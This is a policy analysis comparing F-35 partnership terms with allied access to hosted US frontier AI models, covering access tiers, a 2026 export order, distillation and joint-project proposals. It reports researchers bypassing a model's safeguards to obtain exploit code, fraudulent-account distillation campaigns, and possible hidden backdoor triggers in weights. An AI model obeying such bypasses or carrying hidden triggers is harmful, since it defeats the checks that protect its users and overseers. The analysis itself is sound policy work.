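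An ally with access only to Fable seems to lose little outside the restricted fields. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. But a government agency that defends computer networks wants the model mainly for the restricted abilities.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers through which security teams can apply for those abilities. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an organisation develop attack tools and run authorised break-in tests. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers tests of systems such as those that run power grids and transfers between banks. Each higher tier loosens the safeguards further, but no tier includes the model's weights.

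Foreign governments can in principle apply, since the listed requirements do not include American nationality. A government red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, and give evidence of its skill. Anthropic makes the decisions, but it reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, with the US government. If a Norwegian team needed that tier to test Norway's power grid, the US government would have a say in whether it got access.

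Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. On Anthropic's own developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit on users in the two higher tiers automatically loses access for all its teams until it is back under the limit.

Anthropic also keeps what Mythos users send and receive for 30 days by default to watch for misuse. A security team's requests could reveal where its country's networks are weak, much as F-35 maintenance records can reveal which aircraft are unfit to fly. Anthropic is developing a system that would store the requests on the customer's infrastructure and check them automatically there. The system was not generally available by October 2026, though some customers already had an exemption from the 30-day rule.

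### The order of June 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could also cut off foreign users, regardless of what Anthropic had agreed with them. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

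The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested other models and reported that weaker ones, including a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, could do the same. If so, the order kept allies from an ability they could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

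Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic continued to discuss its foreign partners with the government.

The legal basis for the order was new. Since 2009, businesses had relied on Commerce Department advice that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June letter treated remote use of a model as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of the two rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner.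 An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. Congress was considering a bill to give the department explicit authority over remote access.

The order was also unusually indiscriminate for an American export control. The National Disclosure Policy distinguishes between countries, but under the June letter the same restrictions initially applied to a British government tester and a Chinese intelligence officer. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

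Companies have also objected to case-by-case control. OpenAI first released its model GPT-5.6 that June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI said that it did not want this to become "the long-term default" and that the practice kept the best tools from global partners and others. Anthropic called for a transparent process set out in law. Both companies want to sell abroad, so their interests here are close to those of allied buyers.

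### What allied agencies received

The June order affected the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among others. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos early that month after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later. Some members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to selected defenders, kept an older version, Mythos Preview, throughout. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that they included American companies such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, while ENISA learned that it could no longer join.

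ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA may use the model only for defense. American agencies appear to use it more broadly. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

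A three-month delay matters more here than it would for most software. Anthropic started Glasswing to give defenders time to repair flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A defender that gets the model late loses part of that time. But organisations that have to wait can still get access. Glasswing has grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO, and ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported.

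Britain has a different kind of access through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. The institute was one of the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations had access (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The British government did not criticise Anthropic and pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

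Later that month the White House said it wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It is unclear whether the decision on Mythos 5.1 was already based on this policy. By 11 October the White House had reportedly reversed its block on British testing (Butcher 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph). Britain thus lost and regained a privilege within a few weeks, and no published agreement seems to have constrained Washington either time.

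The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies because of both security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Every hosted user draws on the same stock of chips, so an ally's work can compete with that of American agencies. The security concern had some basis, since unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

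### Selling AI to allies and hosting it in their countries

American policy also encourages AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data storage, models and applications for particular countries, and those that officials select can receive government support, including help with financing. The order leaves existing export controls in place and does not require anyone to share model weights.

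The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, had ranked allies more systematically. It controlled advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models, and it offered the easiest terms to 18 allies and partners. These included seven of the eight states that joined the United States in developing the F-35, with Turkey the exception. The rule ranked countries mainly by how much Washington trusted them, regardless of what they had paid. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, as Mayer Brown notes, and the order of June 2026 made no comparable distinction between countries.

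Companies have begun to offer hosting in allied countries. OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, in coordination with the US government, to help governments build data centres in their own countries. Google offers its Gemini models on equipment that customers can keep in their own buildings without an internet connection, and uses protected chips to guard the weights. This arrangement is close to the sealed hardware described above. NATO's communications agency bought a disconnected Google cloud system in November 2025 for one of the alliance's training and analysis centres.

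In September 2026, Amazon's cloud division became the first cloud provider cleared to handle sensitive data for all NATO members, according to *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* (Tucker, 2026). The clearance concerns data rather than AI models, but a government would need something like it before it could safely give a hosted model its sensitive documents.

These arrangements can protect an ally's data from outsiders without giving the ally control of the model. A data centre in Oslo that runs an American company's model still depends on the company for new versions, and perhaps for permission to keep running. The most sensitive models may not be available even on those terms. Anthropic offers Mythos through its own services and those of large cloud companies, and it lists no option to install the weights on a government's own machines.

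### Proposals for joint projects

A joint project would give allies a share in the model itself, instead of access that its owner can withdraw. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the most centralised plan, in which a single facility, founded by treaty, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else and have cloud companies enforce the ban. The paper suggested a limit of 10^24 calculations, suited to the models of 2023.

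MAGIC is meant to be open to every country, with the United States and China perhaps among its champions, but it would restrict access to its research. Scientists would work in separate compartments on systems cut off from the internet, and the facility would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from member states. The weights would presumably stay inside the facility. *Taking control* (2023), a later description of the plan, also calls for security clearances and strict limits on access.

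Most members would get only the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expected these to be scientific discoveries at first, such as new medicines, and later a share of the economic gains from more general systems. They argued that states would have good reason to join even without seeing the research, because they would be safer and richer.

The plan is weakest on enforcement. The paper proposes no voting rules and does not explain what a member could do if the facility or its host kept the benefits. It suggests a neutral host such as Singapore, which would help, but a state hosting the world's only advanced AI facility might not stay neutral for long. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the plan.

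Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, chose a precedent with clearer rules in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 and owned the satellites jointly, while each country controlled its own ground stations. Members had votes in proportion to their investment. The American member, a company called Comsat, managed the system and began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes, so Comsat could block these decisions but not make them alone.

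Forethought argues that AGI would resemble satellites more than particle physics or bombs, because its main uses would be commercial, and that the United States gained more from Intelsat than it would have from acting alone. Intelsat's voting rules would carry over to an AI project fairly easily. Custody would be harder, because the weights of a jointly owned model have to be stored in a data centre in some country, where the people guarding them could copy them, whereas nobody could take possession of a satellite in orbit.

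"CERN for AI" is a looser label, taken from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states pay according to national income, each has one vote on its council, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory that copied these rules would give small states far more influence than Intelsat did, but it might also have to publish its model weights, which would let adversaries use them.

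Plans that borrow CERN's name do not usually go that far. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the comparison to CERN in February 2025 when she announced EU support for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. The computers would be shared, but a company that trained a model on them would presumably keep the weights. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN for almost the opposite reason, as an example of controlling a technology by keeping the equipment in one place.

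*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies other than the United States and China, build frontier models together without American participation to protect their sovereignty and security. They could then hold the weights themselves, and Washington could not cut off their access. But limited computing power would make this difficult. By the blueprint's figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else, including 5 per cent for the EU. The bridge powers would also need to buy most of their advanced chips from American companies, so the US government could still slow them down.

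A 2026 European plan is much more modest. The European Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for "structured access" to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of the year, according to Techzine. The plan would help Europe examine American models but would not give it ownership of one, and it depends on companies and the US government agreeing to supply the models.

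Very little published work seems to use the F-35 as a model or a warning for sharing AI. Proposals for joint projects tend to draw on scientific laboratories, satellites and arms control. Hausenloy and colleagues, for example, cite CERN, the Manhattan Project and the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, but not the F-35. The Marinero newsletter's comparison with the Starshield satellite network comes close, but it is not about AI. One likely reason the F-35 is rarely used is that most proposals would have allies jointly own an AI system, whereas no F-35 partner had a share in the source code.

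## How well the F-35 arrangement fits a shared AI system

An allied agency that uses a hosted AI model is in roughly the same position as an F-35 partner, because each uses a system whose core belongs to someone else. The table matches the main parts of the F-35 programme with their closest counterparts in AI and shows who controls each.

| F-35 programme | Shared AI system | Who controls it on the F-35 | Who controls it with hosted access |
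|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Weights, training data and training methods | The US government and Lockheed | The owner |
| Executable software | Weights loaded on working computers | The partner holds a copy | The owner |
| Mission data files | Instructions, documents and training examples | The partner, with American tools | The customer writes them and the owner's computers apply them |
| ALIS records | Usage logs | The partner can filter them before they leave | The owner |
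| Software releases | New model versions | The programme sets the schedule and partners load them | The owner, who can switch versions overnight |
| Partner levels | Access levels | Governments negotiated them, mainly around money | The owner, sometimes with its government |

### Source code and weights

Weights are only loosely comparable to source code, though people usually compare the two because owners refuse to hand over either. Source code is valuable because engineers can read it and rewrite the parts that fail. Nobody can read weights this way, and even the company that trained a model only partly understands how they produce an answer. But someone who has the weights can change the model without understanding it, because further training adjusts the weights automatically.

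Weights run like executable software, but their holder can alter them much more easily than an air force can alter an aircraft's program. The training data and methods, which a developer needs to rebuild the model from scratch, are a better counterpart of source code. Companies that publish their weights usually withhold the data and methods. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable downloadable models and found that none came with a full account of how its data was put together.

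The United States gave F-35 partners the executable software, which they could use but hardly change, and kept the source code. An AI owner has no equally safe way to share only part of its system, because a state with usable weights can also retrain them, strip out their safeguards and copy them. Sealed hardware is an attempt to provide one. Without it, an owner that wants as much protection as the United States has for the F-35 must also withhold the weights, which are the counterpart of the executable software that F-35 partners received.

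Weights would also be less useful than source code for detecting sabotage. A partner with the F-35's code could search it for a hidden shutdown command, but one with a model's weights could run millions of tests and still be unable to rule out that some rare phrase makes the model misbehave.

### Data, logs, updates and levels

Mission data files have a closer counterpart in the instructions and documents that a customer gives a model. An analyst who adds a new radar to the F-35's library and a navy that attaches engine manuals to its questions both get better results without changing the underlying software or model. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a customer's own examples, goes further because it can teach a model new skills, whereas a mission data file can describe a radar only by properties the aircraft already measures. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the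 owner has good reason to inspect the examples. The Australian officers who described work on F-35 mission data did not mention American approval of individual files.

Usage logs serve the same purpose as ALIS records, which is to help the system's owner keep it working safely, but usage logs reveal far more. An analyst in Texas has to guess from parts orders that a squadron is preparing for an operation, while someone with a model's logs can read the question a military planner typed. F-35 partners could also solve much of their problem by filtering the data they send, because an aircraft can fly while its flight hours are held on a national server. Users of a hosted model can't hold back their questions in the same way, because the model has to receive a question to answer it.

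F-35 software updates arrive too slowly, while new versions of an AI model can arrive too quickly for the governments using it. Version 30R08 of the F-35 software was still not in service almost four years after its first test flight. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in under six months in 2026. A ministry that has spent weeks checking that a model handles its work reliably may find that the owner has replaced it, whereas an air force waiting for an update can keep flying with the software it has.

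Partner levels are the weakest match. On the F-35, countries that paid for a higher level got staff posts, influence and commercial terms, but no right to the source code. The access levels for Mythos depend on what an applicant wants to do and whether it can show the skill and authority to do it safely, and they bring no influence over the next model. They are more like the National Disclosure Policy, under which American officials decide what each country needs to see. A joint project could use both systems, basing a state's votes on how much it pays and its access on how far it is trusted.

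### Losing access

A partner that lost American support would keep its F-35s, though they would become less useful over weeks, months or years, while access to a hosted model can end in an evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order of June 2026 at 5.21 p.m. Washington time and announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Turkey, by contrast, had years of warnings over the S-400, and then several weeks between the American ultimatum and its suspension.

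Foreign users also had no part in the deal that ended the restrictions. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and help write standards for future models, and in return the Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

In the Bush-Blair statement of 2006, the promises that Britain could "operate" and "employ" the F-35 were easier to make than the promise that it could "upgrade" it, because Britain would keep the aircraft in its own hangars. With a hosted AI model, continued use is harder to promise than upgrades. The owner routinely improves the model for everyone, but every use passes through computers that the owner can switch off.

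### What a thief would gain

A spy who copied the F-35's source code could help an enemy build radars that the aircraft misreads. But the spy's government would still need an airframe, an engine, sensors and factories to produce the aircraft itself. A thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model.

The file containing a model's weights is small enough to steal. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, designed its next model, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the file would be about 3 terabytes, and the intruders who broke into F-35 contractors' networks before 2009 copied several terabytes.

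*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without a government's help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. This makes the argument for keeping few copies stronger for AI than for the F-35. An ally asking for a copy would also have to protect it against foreign intelligence services, a standard far beyond what the small Australian firm that lost F-35 data in 2016 could have met.

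### How use teaches a rival

Flying an F-35 reveals a little about it, which is why the Americans did not want Turkish F-35s near Russian radars. But Russia could not build an F-35 from radar recordings, whereas a model's answers are good material for training another model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many tasks, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

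In a small example from a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a report of a Reuters investigation, describes this paper and more than 300 other Chinese documents, which show training on US models' answers spreading from universities to industry.

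Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described much larger campaigns. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single request often looked harmless, so Anthropic had to recognise the campaigns by their volume and repetition. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model more to learn from. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

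Anthropic later made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba, saying they had made 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the total for the four companies at 44.8 million or more. The NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, the model that Washington had barred all foreigners from using that June.

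The accusers have reasons to emphasise the problem. Anthropic competes with these companies, and SCSP points out that the provider produced the counts itself and that a narrowing gap in test scores does not prove that distillation is the cause. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

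Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had improved their safeguards against distillation, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in a story carried by The Business Times. This is the best evidence that distillation matters, though it is only one anonymous account of one late model. It fits the agencies' view that Chinese developers rely on answers from American models.

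An ally could leak a model's abilities in this way without being disloyal. Martindale wrote in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that companies may be able to stop direct campaigns fairly easily, but that rivals can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to prevent. A defence ministry's archive of the model's answers would be useful training material for anyone who stole it.

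An owner therefore has a reason to watch how its allies use the model, and its defences against distillation could hurt honest users. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. If a detection system mistook an allied agency's heavy use for distillation, the agency might unknowingly get worse answers, which would be closer to the feared F-35 kill switch than anything found in the aircraft.

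### What a partner could use instead

A country that loses access to a hosted model can download another one, whereas the few alternatives to the F-35 take years to bring into service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each leading downloadable model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best downloadable American model, was 177 days behind.

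Other measurements give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the delay has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results may better predict how it handles a ministry's unpublished work. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

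Even ten months is far shorter than the decade Bronk thought Britain would need to replace the F-35. But many allied governments would not want a Chinese model near their military networks, because they could not rule out hidden behaviour by reading its weights. Choosing Ergo instead sets them back another three months, a delay that matters most in computer defence.

The supply of good downloadable models may also shrink. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. If these models depend on distillation, better American defences against it would also make an ally's fallback worse.

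### The host's case and the partner's

An owner can argue that it can share a model widely only because it keeps the weights. If every user had a copy, a thief could steal the whole model from the least careful user, so the owner would admit very few. Keeping the weights allowed Anthropic to expand Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations, including NATO. The F-35 also supports the argument, because seven partners have stayed in the programme and other states have signed up to buy the aircraft, even though none of them has received its source code.

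This is a good reason to refuse allies the weights, but it does not justify the June 2026 order, which cut off users who had never had them.

Partners reply that using a system they don't control makes them dependent, and more so as the system becomes more useful. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and judging partners by how they could help America win the AI race. An ally that relied on an American model to defend its power grid might hesitate to oppose Washington over trade. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, allies could get the computing power they need for advanced AI by building it, renting it from commercial cloud companies or asking to use American facilities case by case, but none of these options is adequate.

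The partner's case is persuasive about the danger of losing access but weaker as an argument for receiving the weights. A state that had obtained a copy of Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been two versions behind by December, and would have had to find the computers to run it. Its most urgent need would be confidence that its access won't end without warning, and an owner can provide much of that confidence while keeping the weights.

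### A state that pays 6 per cent

Suppose the United States sets up a joint AI project costing $50 billion and the Netherlands pays $3 billion, or 6 per cent, about the same share as Britain paid of the F-35's development. An American company trains the model and runs it in Virginia. The Netherlands gets ten posts in the project office and helps set the requirements, as Britain did on the F-35. It also has one seat on a steering board of nine states. It can write its own instructions and training examples for the model but does not receive the weights. A Dutch agency uses the model to protect the computers that control the country's storm-surge barriers.

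On an ordinary day the arrangement works well. The agency sends the model the barriers' control software, and the model finds flaws and drafts repairs. Staff have added notes on Dutch equipment without asking an American, and the Dutch officials in the project office hear early about new features. As the agency uses the model, a list of the barriers' weaknesses builds up in the company's logs.

Then someone attacks the barriers with a new kind of malicious software. The agency can give the model samples and its own findings within the hour, much as a reprogramming laboratory adds a new radar to a mission data file. But the model's safeguards, which only the company can loosen, misclassify the analysis as an attempt to build a weapon and block it. Under F-35 rules, the Dutch would have to send the project office a request and wait for an American contracting officer to arrange the change.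 Fitting the Meteor missile to the F-35 takes years of engineering and tests, but the company might need only a few minutes to change one customer's safeguards, so nearly all of the delay would come from waiting for permission.

A disagreement over how a partner uses the model would be harder to resolve. The Netherlands could send one of its F-35s on a mission that Washington disliked. But if Dutch prosecutors wanted the model to search seized documents for evidence against an American technology company, and Washington objected, their request would still have to go to Virginia, where the company running the model could read, delay or refuse it. The Netherlands could complain to the steering board, but the prosecutors would need a different model in the meantime.

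If the United States expelled the Netherlands, Dutch accounts could stop working that evening, and Dutch staff would have to leave the project office. The country would keep its documents, training examples and stored answers, but lose any adjusted version of the model. It would probably have to negotiate to get back any of its $3 billion. It would have some industrial leverage, as Turkey did, because advanced chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. This leverage might eventually win it time or money, but it would not help the agency if another attack came that night. The agency's best protection would be a downloadable model already installed and tested on its own computers.

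### Terms that would help, and what they would cost

Guaranteed notice would be the easiest improvement. The company and the US government would both promise to give a member, say, 90 days' warning before ending its access, with reasons based on published criteria. The government would have to sign because in June 2026 it overrode whatever Anthropic had agreed with its customers. *What Ukraine's Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access*, a paper from R Street, another Washington think tank, argues for access that the owner can revoke only under public rules.

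Ninety days would give the Dutch agency time to move to another model. But a member under suspicion would also keep its access for that period, and the operators linked to Alibaba carried out 28.8 million exchanges in half that time. The company could reduce the risk by limiting a departing member to its normal number of requests. It would also need the right to suspend an individual account immediately if it were stolen.

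A reserve copy under joint control would protect the Netherlands even after an expulsion. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests encrypting the weights and distributing parts of them among the founding members, whose leaders would all have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. A kill switch would let the Dutch stop the model, but they would also need a way to keep it running.

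The copy's usefulness to America's allies would depend on the rule for unlocking it. Suppose each of the nine members holds one piece of a digital key. If unlocking the copy takes all nine pieces, the United States can veto its use, so the copy doesn't protect the other eight against the United States. If any six pieces are enough, the others can unlock it over American objections, but a thief would still have to steal six.

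A second site would be the most dangerous of the additions. It would hold a complete set of weights, and once the members unlocked them, anyone with physical access might defeat the chips' protections, as the TEE.fail attack did. No one could recall a stolen copy. The site's own copy would go out of date within months, so the project would have to keep sending it the newest and most valuable model. An owner could reasonably refuse a second site while agreeing to the notice period.

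With local logs, the Netherlands would store its own requests and answers, and software on Dutch computers would check them for misuse and send the company only warnings. The list of weaknesses in the storm-surge barriers would then stay out of the company's archive. The requests would still go to Virginia to be answered, so the Dutch would rely on the company's promise not to keep them.

The company would find it harder to detect distillation, because it recognises campaigns by comparing many accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Software that monitored only Dutch traffic could miss the Dutch part of such a campaign. The Dutch archive would also be a new target for thieves seeking training material, so the agency should delete what it does not need.

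A vote on updates would let members object when the company planned to retire a version they relied on or change its safeguards. In Forethought's plan, members get votes according to how much they invest. The United States has 52 per cent, so it could win any simple majority alone, and a member with 6 per cent would have very little influence. But major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. If the project had nine founders and treated retiring a model as a major decision, any four founders could block the retirement, however little they had invested.

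The danger is that voting would delay urgent repairs. If someone discovered a way around the safeguards, the company would have to tell nine governments about the flaw and leave it open while they debated and voted on the repair. The members could let the company make urgent repairs first and review them afterwards, but they would then have to trust the company's judgement of what was urgent, at least until the review.
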